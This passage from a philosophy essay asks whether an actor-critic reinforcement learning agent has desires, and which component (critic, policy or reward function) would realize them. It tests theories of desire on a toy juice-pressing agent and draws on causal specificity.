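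This repair weakens the case for the policy. Suppose that after the third trial someone swaps the buttons, so that the right one now brings the juice. A thirsty person who learned of the swap would press right. The juice agent has nowhere to store this information, because its preferences connect one stimulus, the light, with one movement. It would press left with a probability of 0.69, and still with a probability of about 0.63 after one press that brought no juice.

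Pineda-Oliva uses these same features to distinguish habits from desires. A habit needs a specific stimulus and always produces the same behavior, like Pineda-Oliva's habit of pacing when the phone rings. A desire to visit Canada can show itself in many situations and lead to many different actions. By this standard, the juice agent's policy contains something more like a habit. On the simple motivational theory it realizes a desire for juice, but on the more plausible version an agent this rigid may have no desires at all.

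The best-known objection to the motivational theory is that a disposition to act isn't enough for desire. Warren Quinn (1993) imagined being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't do it to hear music or anything else. Most people are reluctant to say that Radioman, as philosophers call this character, wants to turn on radios. Smithies and Weiss point out that Radioman is not disposed to feel attracted to turning them on, and they argue that desires give us reasons to act only insofar as they are dispositions to have such feelings.

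Pineda-Oliva replies that Radioman does have the desire, and that the case seems odd only because he has no further purpose. People do many things for their own sake, such as following a bird's flight. If the strange state instead made Radioman seek noise, so that in a quiet room he turned on the radio, opened the windows and started singing, we would readily say he wanted noise. If he insists that he detests turning on radios, he may be like a drug addict who wants the drug and also wants not to want it.

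The noisy version is convincing, but the noise lover uses whatever means are available, whereas Quinn's Radioman has one response to one kind of object. That difference is what separates desires from habits, so Pineda-Oliva might do better to say that Radioman only has a habit. This would protect the theory, though it would also exclude the juice agent's policy.

An engineer could build an artificial Radioman by typing the preferences 0.4 and −0.4 into a program that never receives reward. The program would press the left button as often as the juice agent does after three trials. If the juice agent wants juice and the program wants nothing, the difference between them must lie outside the policy.

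Another of Pineda-Oliva's arguments counts against the critic. Desires typically end once we believe they are satisfied. After asking the boss for a raise, I no longer want to ask, though I may still think asking was a good idea. The critic's values resemble the lasting opinion more than the desire. Getting the cup does not lower V(cup), and in the first three trials drinking the juice raised it. Pineda-Oliva treats a love of chocolate as a liking, which is not itself a desire but disposes a person to keep forming desires for chocolate. V(cup) seems to be a liking in this sense.

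The policy has much the same problem, though. Drinking leaves the preference for left at 0.400, and the agent stops pressing only because the light has gone. Besides, many philosophers accept standing desires, which people have even while asleep, in addition to the occurrent desires affecting them at the moment. They could count a love of chocolate as a standing desire. The theories that locate desire in the reward system are about standing desires in this sense.

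### The reward theory and the reward function

The reward theory avoids the Radioman objection by making action a typical effect of desire instead of its essence. Timothy Schroeder proposed the theory in 2004 and later developed it with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014), which treats intrinsic desires (desires for things for their own sake) as brain states that commonly cause impulses to act but need not. Arpaly and Schroeder start from the everyday role of desire, look for whatever in the brain plays it, and identify desires with states of that system, much as chemists identified water with H2O. They settle on the reward system, which releases dopamine and affects action, feeling and attention.

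Pober (2024) explains in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* that something is a reward for an organism, in the technical sense used here, if it triggers a particular kind of learning. To desire something intrinsically is to constitute it as a reward in this sense. In Arpaly and Schroeder's example, Juan, an inexperienced dancer, matches his partner's step, and his partner smiles. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, the smile was a reward. Juan probably wanted the smile as an instance of something he wants for its own sake, such as approval. Arpaly and Schroeder call a desire of this kind a "realizer desire", which is unrelated to the realizers of mental states.

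*Can machines have desires?*, a paper by Tan at Brown University, defends the theory with cases in which the usual signs of reward are missing. Galen Strawson's imaginary Weather Watchers cannot move, but they delight in sunshine and fear storms. They seem to treat good weather as a reward without being disposed to do anything about it. Tan also cites a 1991 experiment in which hospitalized heroin addicts pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes for 3.75 milligrams of morphine, though the dose gave them no pleasure and they rated it as worthless. They would not do the same for saline.

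Tan argues that a learning signal is present in all such cases and is therefore what makes something a reward, but the cases don't quite show this. Strawson's story is about feelings and does not mention learning, so it supports a theory based on pleasure at least as well. The morphine experiment separates desire from pleasure, but the motivational theory can explain the 3,000 lever presses without appealing to a learning signal.

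A more basic worry is that the theory blurs two notions of reward. According to a review of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, the ordinary notion involves desert, or at least conscious work toward a goal, and Schroeder confuses it with the psychologist's notion of whatever reinforces behavior. The difference matters because one argument for the theory starts from the observation that we reward people by giving them what they want. That is true of rewards in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't follow that a learner wants whatever reinforces its behavior. Likewise, engineers' calling r a reward doesn't show that an agent wants it.

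The theory also requires a choice between the side of the reward system that computes how much reward the organism is receiving and the side that computes how much it can expect next. On Pober's account, the system computes both continuously and learns from the difference. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with lasting states of the receiving side. On their view, to desire juice is to be organized so that representing oneself as having juice would contribute to a learning signal. Pober compares this state to a light bulb, which exists whether or not anyone has switched it on.

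In an artificial agent, the closest counterpart is the reward function. It assigns 1 to drinking juice, and this number enters the prediction error without any prior learning. The review of Schroeder's book adds that the representation of an intrinsically desired object must be able to send reward signals without relying on its association with anything else. Drinking juice meets this condition, but the cup doesn't, since it produced an error of 0.45 on the second trial only because the critic had learned that reward follows it. So on the reward theory, the agent intrinsically desires to drink juice and wants the cup at most as a means.

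The match is imperfect in two ways. First, Arpaly and Schroeder's theory requires the organism to use its own capacity to represent what it desires, but a reward function can read a sensor the agent cannot access, so an engineer could reward an agent for something it cannot represent. Second, textbooks place the reward function in the environment, so the theory would locate the agent's desires outside the agent.

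The encyclopedia entry contrasts Schroeder's theory with Carolyn Morillo's, which also draws on the dopamine system. Morillo identified desires with episodes of pleasure, and episodes of pleasure with the release of dopamine. Haas reports that the firing of dopamine neurons closely follows the prediction error, so Morillo's theory would seem to pick out d. That would be a strange result for the juice agent. Because d shrinks as learning proceeds, the agent would lose its desire for juice as it became good at getting it.

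### The revised reward theory and the critic

Pober agrees that desires are states of the reward system but thinks that Arpaly and Schroeder identified them with the wrong part of it. Pober supports this with two examples. Marge has never eaten frog legs and expects to hate them. She tries them at a dinner party to avoid upsetting the host, and loves them. Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. As an adult he buys one, his mouth waters as he unwraps it, and he finds it much too sweet.

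The reward theory implies that Marge wanted frog legs all along and that Homer did not want the bar, since the frog legs turned out to be rewarding for her and the bar was not rewarding for him. Pober finds this quite wrong but admits that Arpaly and Schroeder can explain it. Perhaps Marge wanted food that tastes like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do, while Homer wanted a certain taste and was mistaken about where to find it. Pober thinks it is more natural to say that Homer wanted the bar and that Marge acquired a desire for frog legs at dinner.

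Before its first trial, the juice agent is like Marge, since juice will reward it but it does not expect this. An engineer could make it like Homer by changing the reward for drinking to 0 after the third trial. The agent would still favor the left button, V(cup) would still be 0.875, and the next drink would produce an error of −0.875.

On the revised theory, to desire something is for one's reward system to expect it to be rewarding; believing that it will be rewarding isn't enough. Marge's low opinion of frog legs was a belief, whereas Homer's watering mouth was a sign of what his reward system predicted.

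Pober illustrates this kind of expectation with an experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues (1992), on which the juice agent is loosely modeled. Monkeys received apple juice if they pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. At first they pressed both levers somewhat erratically, and activity in their dopamine system rose when they received the juice. Later they pressed only the left lever, and the activity rose when the light blinked. The juice no longer produced a rise, because the monkeys fully expected it.

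The juice agent behaves the same way if we add long, unpredictable waits in the dark between trials, which keep the critic's value for the dark close to 0. On the first trial, the light produces no error and the drink produces an error of 1. After long training, V(light) is about 0.9 and V(cup) is about 1, so the arrival of the light produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81, and the drink produces an error of 1 − 1 = 0.

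Pober identifies a monkey's desire for juice with the lasting state that makes its reward system respond to signs of juice. In an actor-critic agent, the critic responds to such signs by predicting reward, so the revised theory seems to pick out the critic. This is an inference, because Pober writes about brains and does not discuss actor-critic agents, although the paper's description of the reward system paraphrases the standard reinforcement learning textbook. If this inference is right, Pober's earlier claim that mental states are core realizers would suggest that some state of the critic is the agent's desire.

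But Pober requires the brain to contain a link between the light and juice for the light to be part of a desire for juice, and the critic has no such link. It stores only a single number for the light. If a bell signaled water, and water was worth as much as juice, V(bell) and V(light) would both be 0.9, and nothing in the critic would make one about water and the other about juice. Because the critic stores how much reward to expect but not what will provide it, it is a better candidate for the strength of a desire than for its object.

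Haas avoids part of this problem by proposing that to desire something is to unconsciously attribute either reward or expected value to it. Unlike the reward theory, Haas's account covers things we want only as a means to something else. In the juice agent, the account would pick out the reward function for the desire to drink and the critic for the desire for the cup. Two components would then realize two different desires, which fits neither the single-component view nor the distributed view.

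### The argument from timing

Pober's main argument for the revised theory, which does not depend on Marge or Homer, starts from the claim that desires typically make us try to get things before we have them. The receiving side of the reward system responds to a reward only when it arrives, which is too late to cause the effort that obtained it. The expecting side responds as soon as the reward is in prospect, so occurrent desires must be activity on that side. An occurrent desire is just a standing desire that has become active, so standing desires must be states of the expecting side too.

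Arpaly and Schroeder could reject the first step, because they use the everyday role of desire to find the right kind of brain state but do not think that desire's familiar effects define it. Pober finds it curious that they ask which system causes what desires cause, but never which state of that system does. The point seems fair, since they chose the reward system because it plays the causal roles of desire.

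The argument is harder to apply to an actor-critic agent. It counts against the reward function, since the reward of 1 arrives a step after the agent has pressed the button. But it counts almost as strongly against the critic, because the standard agent does not use V(light) to choose a button, even though that value is available in time. Only the policy's preferences both exist before the press and help to cause it. In Schroeder's model of the brain, by contrast, the basal ganglia help both to compute reward and to produce movement.

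Someone who favors the critic could reply that it motivates the agent from one trial to the next, as its estimate for the cup did on the second trial. But the reward function has the same sort of influence, only less directly, because the reward for the first drink produced that estimate. So if influence through learning is enough to count as motivating the agent, timing is no longer a reason to prefer the critic to the reward function, and if it isn't enough, timing is a reason to prefer the policy.

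Addiction is a case where the choice between reward and expectation has moral consequences. Addictive drugs flood the reward system with dopamine, and Pober says this makes the system keep expecting more reward from the drug than the drug delivers. Pober bases this on work by Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, who interpret the findings differently. The juice agent would correct such a mistake, but in addiction the correction fails. If someone set V(cup) to 5, the juice agent's next drink would produce an error of −4 and lower the value to 3.

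For Arpaly and Schroeder, the inflated expectation adds motivation that does not come from the addict's desire, so an addict who does wrong is less to blame than someone whose desire was as strong as the addict's motivation. The revised theory identifies the expectation with the desire, so this particular excuse fails. The reviewer of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews agrees that we judge a parent who leaves infants in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine a little less harshly than one who does it to watch football. But the reviewer doubts that the addict's cravings are stronger than the addict's desires, since a craving may simply be what a strong, unsatisfied desire feels like. This position is closer to Pober's view, though it is a judgment about desire rather than a finding about dopamine.

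### Can a prediction be a desire?

Arpaly and Schroeder considered identifying desires with expected reward but rejected the idea because predictions, unlike desires, are true or false. If no juice arrives, a desire for juice is unsatisfied, but it isn't false. This would rule out the critic, whose estimates are only predictions of reward. The objection doesn't apply to the receiving side of the reward system, because on their view its activity determines how much reward the organism is getting and so can't be inaccurate. Similarly, if the juice agent's reward function returns 1, the reward is 1.

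The objection rests on a traditional contrast between beliefs and desires, known as direction of fit. We should change a belief that doesn't match the world, but when the world doesn't match a desire, we should, other things being equal, try to change the world.

Pober replies with a distinction that Bence Nanay drew in 2023. Intrinsic direction of fit concerns the relation between a representation and what it represents, while extrinsic direction of fit concerns how a system uses the representation. Suppose you both believe and want it to be sunny in Boston tomorrow. Both states have the same content, which tomorrow's weather will make true or false. If the morning is gray, you should drop the belief, but you can keep the desire, which would give you a reason to use a weather machine if you had one. Beliefs and desires therefore differ only in extrinsic direction of fit. A desire can have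 the content of a prediction if we don't treat it as we treat predictive beliefs.

The reply succeeds against the objection as Arpaly and Schroeder state it, since a state whose content can be true or false can still be a desire. But the reply makes whether a state is a desire depend on how the agent uses it, and an actor-critic agent uses the critic's estimates in two ways. When the juice brings less reward than the critic estimated, the critic lowers its estimate, just as we revise a false belief. The policy also learns to favor actions that lead to states with high estimates, which is more like trying to make the world match a desire. This second use requires the policy, so if the estimates have the direction of fit of a desire, they have it because of how the critic and the policy are connected.

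The Boston example also has a problem. Its belief and desire are both about sunshine, but a prediction of reward and a desire are usually about different things. Homer wanted a Milky Way bar and got one, so his desire was satisfied, but his reward system's prediction was false because the bar was not rewarding. Pober could say that the desire is only for the thing the prediction is about, and that the amount of predicted reward determines the desire's strength. The system would then have to represent the bar as the source of the reward, and an estimate of future reward alone does not do that.

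### Tan's argument for desires in a CartPole program

Tan applies the original reward theory directly to an actor-critic program that plays CartPole. In this game, a pole stands on a cart, attached by a joint with no motor, and the program has to keep the pole from falling by moving the cart forward or backward along a track. The reward theory requires that an agent be able to represent things as rewards, so Tan first has to show that such a program represents anything at all.

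For this Tan uses Nicholas Shea's theory of representation (2018), on which internal states have content because of the part they play in how a system performs certain tasks. The system must produce an outcome robustly, meaning in varied circumstances. A trained CartPole program keeps the pole upright whichever way it tips, which a program that always moved the cart to the right could not do. The outcome must also result from a stabilizing process, such as natural selection or learning from feedback. The trained program meets this condition because it learned from its errors, unlike a ball that bounces around a box until it happens to fall through a hole. Finally, the system must exploit correlations between its internal states and relevant features of its environment.

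Tan's main example of such a correlation is the prediction error, which indicates whether the reward was higher or lower than the critic estimated and also acts as an instruction to adjust the estimate. The correlation is perfect because the program calculates the error from the reward and the estimate. But the example is awkward because the critic's estimate is inside the program, not in the environment. The program's information about the pole's angle would have been a better example and would support the same conclusion.

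Tan then identifies r, the reward received, as the quantity that represents something as a reward. Because of its place in the formula for the error, r makes the program more likely to repeat whatever brought a higher reward than the critic estimated. Tan's program has a critic, but the argument does not locate the program's desires in it. The argument also leaves unclear what the program desires. On the reward theory, an agent has to constitute some state of affairs, such as the pole's staying upright, as a reward. Tan concludes that the program constitutes r as a reward, but r is only the number that the program receives when things go well.

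The program that Tan describes also differs from a standard actor-critic agent. Its critic estimates the reward for each of the two actions, and a higher estimate makes the actor more likely to choose that action. In the standard algorithm, the critic estimates the values of states and affects the policy only through training. Tan's formula for the prediction error, r − V, also leaves out the estimated value of the next state. Tan's program is in some ways closer to DQN, which chooses actions by their estimated value.

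Tan's conclusion about r holds for both designs, because r contributes to the learning signal in each. Tan's argument that the critic's estimates have content is less secure, because it relies on how the actor uses them to select actions. For a standard agent, the argument would have to rely on how the estimates train the policy. The difference also affects Pober's argument from timing, because Pober thinks a desire must help cause the action that follows it. The critic's estimates do this in Tan's program but not in a standard agent.

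## The argument that the critic is the core realizer

The critic in a standard actor-critic agent never selects an action, so it may seem an odd place to look for a desire. The distinction between core and total realizers makes the idea more plausible, because a core realizer doesn't have to do everything that a desire does. It only has to do the crucial part. This suggests an argument:

1. The defining role of a desire is to treat an outcome as worth getting, and so to guide learning and pursuit.
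2. In an actor-critic agent, the critic's value estimates play the crucial part in that role.
3. Whatever plays the crucial part in the role of a mental state is the core realizer of that state.
4. The critic alone does not suffice for desire.

If all this is true, the critic is the core realizer of the agent's desires, and the other components belong at most to the total realizer.

The argument is a reconstruction from several sources. Pober's theory of desire supports premises 1 and 2, but the theory is about brains, and applying it to actor-critic agents is an inference. Premise 3 follows Wilson's definition of a core realization. In premise 4, the critic has the role that C-fibers have in Wilson's account. Most of the argument's problems come from the word "crucial", which must mean the same thing in premises 2 and 3 for the conclusion to follow.

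### Does desire have a single role?

Premise 1 is not neutral between theories of desire, since the motivational theory favors the policy as the core realizer. The argument for the critic requires that learning also be part of the role of desire.

Arpaly, Schroeder and Pober share a method, natural kindism, that can connect desire with learning. According to natural kindism, if a single natural kind in the brain plays the everyday role of a mental state, the mental state belongs to that kind and has the kind's other properties too, including ones that nobody would have guessed from everyday psychology. All three take the reward system to be the natural kind that plays the role of desire. Since the reward system is a learning system, desire is connected with learning on their view.

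But the method does not always lead to a single kind. Paul Griffiths, who developed it for emotions, argued that basic emotions such as anger are states of an automatic "affect program", whereas other emotions involve higher cognition. "Emotion" would then cover at least two kinds, much as "jade" covers two minerals. Griffiths concluded that scientists should stop using "emotion" as an explanatory term. Desire in the juice agent may be divided in the same way. The critic's estimates guide learning and the policy's preferences guide pursuit, so perhaps no state in the agent plays the whole role of desire and these two each play half of it.

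A defender of the critic can reply that premise 1 describes one job with two results. The critic estimates that the cup is worth getting, and in an agent of this design, that estimate guides pursuit by training the policy to press the button that leads to the cup.

The reply is coherent, but it stretches the idea of guidance. A person who finds out that the cup now holds vinegar can stop reaching for it at once. If an engineer lowers V(cup), the juice agent has to press left and arrive at the cup before the lower value has any effect on its policy. Premise 1 supports the critic only if this delayed effect counts as guidance, and a motivational theorist has no reason to accept that it does.

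### Wanting the juice and wanting the light

Premise 2 faces an objection even if we accept premise 1. After long training, V(cup) is about 1 and V(light) is about 0.9. The agent presumably doesn't want the light for its own sake, since the light only signals that juice is available. Yet the critic stores the same sort of number for both, so its values don't distinguish what the agent wants for its own sake from what leads to it. The reward function does distinguish them, because it assigns 1 to drinking and 0 to everything else.

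Strictly speaking, the critic has no value for drinking. The cup is the state just before the drink, so V(cup) is also the value of something that leads to reward. Pober notes a similar complication in the experiment with monkeys and apple juice. Early on, the monkeys' dopamine system responded when they received the juice, although drinking it is presumably what is rewarding in itself. Pober suggests that the monkeys had tasted juice before, so receiving it already predicted the drink, just as a banana's yellow skin comes to predict its taste.

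Pober's own theory contains an answer, which is that a learned cue such as the light indicates a standing desire and is not necessarily something the animal desires. The high value of the light would then show that the agent wants juice. But reading V(light) this way requires a link between light and juice, which the critic lacks.

Another answer is that we can work out from the critic's values where the reward comes. In a fully trained agent, the value of a state equals the reward expected on leaving it plus the discounted value of the next state, so subtracting the second from the total leaves the first:

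- Light: 0.9 − (0.9 × 1) = 0
- Cup: 1 − 0 = 1

This gives the right result if we know that the cup follows the light, but it fails while the agent is still learning. After trial three, the same calculation for the light gives 0.45 − (0.9 × 0.875), or about −0.34, as if pressing the left button were painful.

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an essay about agents that plan with a learned model of the world, recommends addressing this kind of ambiguity by giving the agent a reward model as well as a value function. The reward model learns to predict the reward at each step. Without it, if the estimated value suddenly drops when the agent imagines a course of action, the drop could mean that the agent expects a reward at that step, or just that its value estimates are inconsistent. The essay identifies the agent's desires with the value function and the reward model together.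 If the juice agent had a reward model that learned at the same rate as its critic, after trial three the model would predict a reward of 0 for pressing left and 0.875 for drinking.

This answers the objection for agents that have a reward model, but their core realizer would then be larger than the critic. For the standard agent, a defender of the critic has to claim slightly less. Things that lead to reward are also worth getting, so the critic may still play the crucial part in desire in the broad sense, which includes wanting things as a means. It is a much weaker candidate for the core of an intrinsic desire.

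### A critic transplant

We can test how much depends on the critic by changing one of its values. After trial three, V(cup) is 0.875, V(light) is 0.45 and the probability of pressing left is 0.69. Suppose an engineer now sets V(cup) to 0, the value it would have in an agent that had never tasted juice, and changes nothing else. Drinking still brings a reward of 1.

The change has no effect on the next choice. But if the agent presses left, the prediction error is 0 + (0.9 × 0) − 0.45 = −0.45, and the probability of left falls from 0.69 to 0.63, even though pressing left still leads to juice. The agent then drinks, which gives an error of 1 and restores V(cup) to 0.5. V(light) has meanwhile dropped to 0.225, so the next left press gives an error of 0.45 − 0.225 = 0.225 and raises the probability to 0.67.

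The opposite intervention sets the reward for drinking to 0 and leaves the critic unchanged. The table gives the probability of pressing left after each press for the two altered agents and an unaltered one, assuming all three happen to press left every time.

| Change after trial 3 | Before trial 4 | After press 4 | After press 5 | After press 6 | After press 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
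| V(cup) set to 0 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Reward for drinking set to 0 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

On the fourth press, the critic's values determine which way the policy changes, regardless of the reward function. The agent with the intact critic becomes more likely to press left for juice that no longer brings reward, and the agent with the altered critic becomes less likely to press left for juice that still does. From the fifth press on, the reward function determines the direction of change.

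This gives the reward function a good claim to be the core instead. It repaired the critic within a few trials, and when the reward changed instead, the critic adjusted, with V(cup) falling to 0.44, then 0.22, then 0.11. The critic can't repair or change the reward function. The reward function also identifies drinking as rewarding in itself, which the critic did not do.

The obvious reply is that the cause of a state is not the state itself. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* illustrates this with an agent that has desires and a little demon that edits them. The demon sees the reward signal, compares it with how much the agent desired what has just happened, and adjusts the desires to reduce any mismatch. It doesn't understand the world or what the desires are about. On this picture, the whole system maximizes reward, but only the agent has the desires.

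The essay supports the picture with a human example. Its author knows that the hypothalamus and brainstem can edit a person's desires, and doesn't mind if they change a preference from chocolate to strawberry ice cream, but would mind very much if they gradually ended a parent's love for their children. This fear makes sense if the love is something the reward machinery can change, but would be harder to explain if the love were a setting of the machinery itself.

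The picture fits the juice agent less well because the essay is about agents that consult their values when they plan, and the juice agent does not plan. The demon is also important in the essay because only it can systematically shift the agent's desires toward particular things in the world. The reward function therefore still explains why the agent wants juice instead of something else.

One variation on the transplant is awkward for the view that the critic is the core realizer. If the engineer sets V(light) to 0 as well as V(cup), the next left press produces an error of 0 and the probability of left stays at 0.69. Erasing the whole critic therefore has less immediate effect on the policy than erasing half of it. In the original transplant, the policy changed because V(light) still predicted reward and V(cup) no longer did. The policy changes in response to the prediction error, which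 compares one estimate with the next, rather than to any single estimate.

### The prediction error and the policy as rivals

This suggests that the prediction error might be the core realizer. The critic and the reward function influence the policy only through the error, so if we hold the error fixed, changing either one doesn't affect how the policy changes.

However, the error is a poor guide to what the agent expects from juice. It was 0.45 at the light on both the second and third trials, although V(cup) had risen from 0.5 to 0.75 in between. It also fades as the agent masters the task. Pober agrees with Arpaly and Schroeder that a momentary learning signal can't be a standing desire, though it might be a good account of an occurrent one.

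*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* adds a reason to think that desires outlast the errors that produce them. Children learn that candy predicts certain reward signals. Later they may learn that certain signals in their own brains predict the same rewards equally well, but they don't automatically come to want those brain signals, because they already predict the reward correctly and no error is left to create a new desire. They still want candy, even though the error that created that desire is gone.

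The policy is a more serious rival to the critic as the core realizer. If the engineer sets both preferences to 0 after trial three, the probability of left drops to 0.50 before any further learning. No change to the critic or the reward function has such an immediate effect.

The critic can then rebuild the policy. One left press would raise the probability of left to 0.58, and one right press, which gives an error of −0.45, would raise it to 0.61. The defender of the critic can't consistently take this as evidence that the critic is the core, because the reward function can rebuild the critic in the same way, and the defender has just denied that this makes the reward function the core. By the same reasoning, perhaps the policy is the core and the critic is part of what produces it.

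To resist this, the defender must find something the critic has and the policy lacks. The best candidate is premise 1's idea of treating an outcome as worth getting. V(cup) estimates how much reward will follow from the cup, so it can plausibly count as an evaluation, while the preference for left isn't an estimate of anything. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on premise 1's requirement that a desire evaluate its object. Without that requirement, the experiments on the juice agent would favor the policy for immediate choices and the reward function in the long run.

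### Can "crucial" mean more than "salient to us"?

Premise 3 is true by definition if we use Wilson's account of the core. But Wilson's core depends on what we ask, so the conclusion then partly reflects our choice of question. We will think of the critic if we ask why the agent's behavior changed on trial two, but of the policy if we ask why it pressed left a moment ago.

Philosophers of causation call this the problem of causal selection. A fire needs oxygen as well as a spark, yet we usually call only the spark the cause. Ferreira Ruiz (2021) explains in *What is Causal Specificity About, and What is it Good for* that some philosophers trace the standard view to John Stuart Mill, who held that our interests determine which condition we select. Biologists have a similar problem with genes. A cell needs DNA to make RNA, but it also needs many other molecules, and some philosophers deny that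 DNA is deeply different from the rest.

One response to them relies on James Woodward's notion of causal specificity. Woodward compares a radio's tuning dial with its on/off switch. Both affect what we hear, but the dial has many positions that bring in many different stations, while the switch can only turn the radio on or off. In general, a cause is specific to an effect insofar as three conditions hold:

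- The cause and the effect each have many possible states.
- Putting the cause into a given state always produces the same state of the effect, and few states of the cause share a result.
- Most states of the effect result from some state of the cause.

The ideal case is a one-to-one mapping. DNA comes close, since different sequences give different RNA molecules. RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, is more like a switch, because altering it mostly slows or stops the copying.

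Nobody seems to have applied this notion to actor-critic agents, but doing so is fairly simple. It excludes the power supply, which the agent needs but which works like a switch. For the remaining candidates, the answer depends on which effect we choose. The last column of the table is for a hypothetical bigger juice agent that has twenty buttons for twenty different drinks and never stops trying them all.

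| What the engineer changes | Effect on the next choice | Effect on how the next left press changes the policy | Effect on the drink the agent settles on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's preferences | Fine control | Control of the size of the change but not its direction | None that lasts |
| V(cup) | None | Fine control of size and direction | None that lasts |
| The prediction error at that press | None | Fine control of size and direction | None that lasts |
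| The reward for drinking | None | None | Fine control |

An engineer could make the bigger agent settle on any of the twenty drinks by rewarding that drink. Giving the agent false values or preferences would not have this effect, because further experience would correct them. So the policy is the most specific cause of the agent's next choice, the reward function of what it finally pursues, and the critic of how the policy is about to change.

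Even there, the critic ranks equally with the prediction error, and an engineer who attached a reward to the press itself could control the change just as finely. *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology* (Weber 2017) raises a parallel difficulty about transfer RNA, the molecules that carry amino acids to a growing protein. If we altered which amino acid each molecule carries, we could make many different proteins from the same genetic message. Woodward's notion would then rank transfer RNA alongside the message, although biologists don't think of transfer RNA as specifying the protein.

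One could try to break such ties by considering only causes that actually vary, as Kenneth Waters proposed for biology. Weber observes that transfer RNA, for example, hardly varies among living things. But the result depends on the population. Among copies of the juice agent at different stages of training, the critic and policy vary but the reward function doesn't. Among agents built to seek different drinks, the reward function accounts for the difference. Weber also points out that immature red blood cells called reticulocytes make only hemoglobin, so nothing varies, yet we would still say that their genetic message specifies the protein. Likewise, we should be able to ask what realizes a single agent's desire without comparing that agent with others.

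Weber's own proposal is to count only some hypothetical changes as relevant. A student who failed a test would have avoided the grade if they hadn't stayed up late drinking, or if a lion had eaten the teacher, but only the first possibility is worth considering. For biology, Weber counts changes that natural processes such as mutation could cause and that the organism could survive. The closest equivalent for the juice agent might be changes that its own learning could produce. This would rule out the reward function, which learning doesn't change, but keep the critic, the prediction error and the policy.

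That is probably the best case for the critic over the reward function, but it needs a reason to treat learning as the normal source of change. Engineers routinely adjust reward functions while developing an agent, so to them a change in the reward function is as normal as a change in value. The choice of which changes to consider therefore again depends on our interests.

Measuring specificity doesn't avoid the problem. In *Measuring causal specificity*, Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues define specificity as the amount of information that interventions on a cause carry about an effect, and show that this amount is not well defined until we assign probabilities to the states of the cause. Suppose we want to know whether the next left press will strengthen or weaken the preference for left. If an engineer sets V(cup) to either 0 or 0.875 with equal probability, V(cup) carries one bit of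 information about the answer, because 0 weakens the preference and 0.875 strengthens it. If the engineer only chooses values between 0.6 and 1, the preference always gets stronger, so V(cup) carries no information about the answer.

Ferreira Ruiz's more basic objection is that specificity combines two independent properties, repertoire and connectedness. Repertoire is how many states the cause and effect have, and connectedness is how close the mapping between them is to one-to-one. A switch has a tiny repertoire but perfect connectedness. A dial with twenty positions has a larger repertoire, but if twelve of them bring in the same program, its connectedness is worse. When one cause has the larger repertoire and another the better connectedness, there may be no fact about which is more specific. V(cup) can take any number of values, but every value above 0.5 strengthens the preference for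 left and every value below 0.5 weakens it. A reward that could only be 0 or 1 would have just two states, but if we set it before training began, each would lead to a different result, either a lasting preference for left or none.

So causal specificity can make "crucial" mean more than "salient", but only after we have settled which effect matters and which changes count. How finely each component controls that effect is then an objective matter. Premise 1 mentions both learning and pursuit, and these favor different components. The defender of the critic could revise the premise to say that the essential effect of a desire is to change what the agent is inclined to do. The argument would then work better, but the motivational theorist would be even less likely to accept it.

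Premise 3 also assumes that the crucial role belongs to one part. Block (2005), in *Two neural correlates of consciousness*, gives a reason to be cautious about this assumption. Magnetic pulses to a brain area called MT/V5 make people see moving flashes. In one experiment, researchers followed such a pulse with another to V1, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. When the second pulse came 5 to 45 milliseconds after the first, subjects reported that the flashes were mostly stationary. Signals take about that long to travel back from MT/V5 to V1. Block concludes that the core neural basis of seeing motion is probably activity in MT/V5 together with feedback loops to and from lower areas.

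The core of a desire might be a loop too, in which the critic's values change the policy, the policy changes what the agent does, and the resulting rewards change the critic's values. The analogy with vision doesn't prove that the core is a loop, but it makes it risky to assume that the core must be one of the components engineers have labeled.

### Is the critic ever enough by itself?

Hardly anyone would deny premise 4. Writing the numbers 0.45 and 0.875 on a sheet of paper would not give the paper a desire for juice.

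In a more interesting challenge, the critic keeps running but no longer influences behavior. Suppose a random device replaces the policy and presses each button half the time. The critic would still learn that the cup is worth about 1, and V(light) would average about 0.45, since juice would follow the light on half the trials. On the motivational theory, this system does not desire juice, but people who think that Strawson's immobile Weather Watchers want sunshine might say that it does.

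Even if they are right, the critic can do this only because it receives a description of the current state, which lets it tell the light from the cup, and because a history of rewards has shaped its values. Without these, 0.875 would not be an estimate of anything. Premise 4 therefore survives, but it leaves open how much we have to add to the critic to get a desire. A motivational theorist would insist on a policy, while someone who thinks Weather Watchers are possible might require only the right inputs and the right history.

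## What the total realizer includes and where it ends

If the critic is the core realizer of the juice agent's desires, every other component is either a non-core part of the total realizer, a background condition or irrelevant. Under Wilson's definitions, a component is a non-core part if its state belongs to the system that realizes the desire, and a background condition if its state is only needed for that system to work.

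A larger example, a hypothetical kitchen robot, makes the sorting choices clearer. It has the same kind of critic and policy as the juice agent, plus a camera and a world model. Both agents need a state encoder, which turns raw input into the state description that the critic and policy receive. The juice agent's encoder is only a sensor and a rule that labels the light 0 and the cup 1, while the robot's is a neural network that turns camera images into lists of numbers.

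The table shows where each component most naturally belongs if the critic is the core realizer. Wilson's definitions cover computational systems, but these placements are inferences.

| Component | Place | Reason | Why someone might disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| State encoder | Non-core part | It determines which situation each value is about | It may belong to the core |
| Policy | Non-core part | It turns what the critic has learned into action | Some theories allow desire without action |
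| World model (robot only) | Non-core part | It predicts how to get what the agent wants, as beliefs do | It may not be a separate part |
| Learning rule | Non-core part | It makes the policy favor what the critic values | Few would |
| Reward function | Non-core part | It determines what the critic learns to value | It may lie outside the agent, or be the core |
| Memory and processor | Core and non-core parts | They store and run the other components | Few would |
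| Power supply | Background condition | The agent stops without it | Few would |
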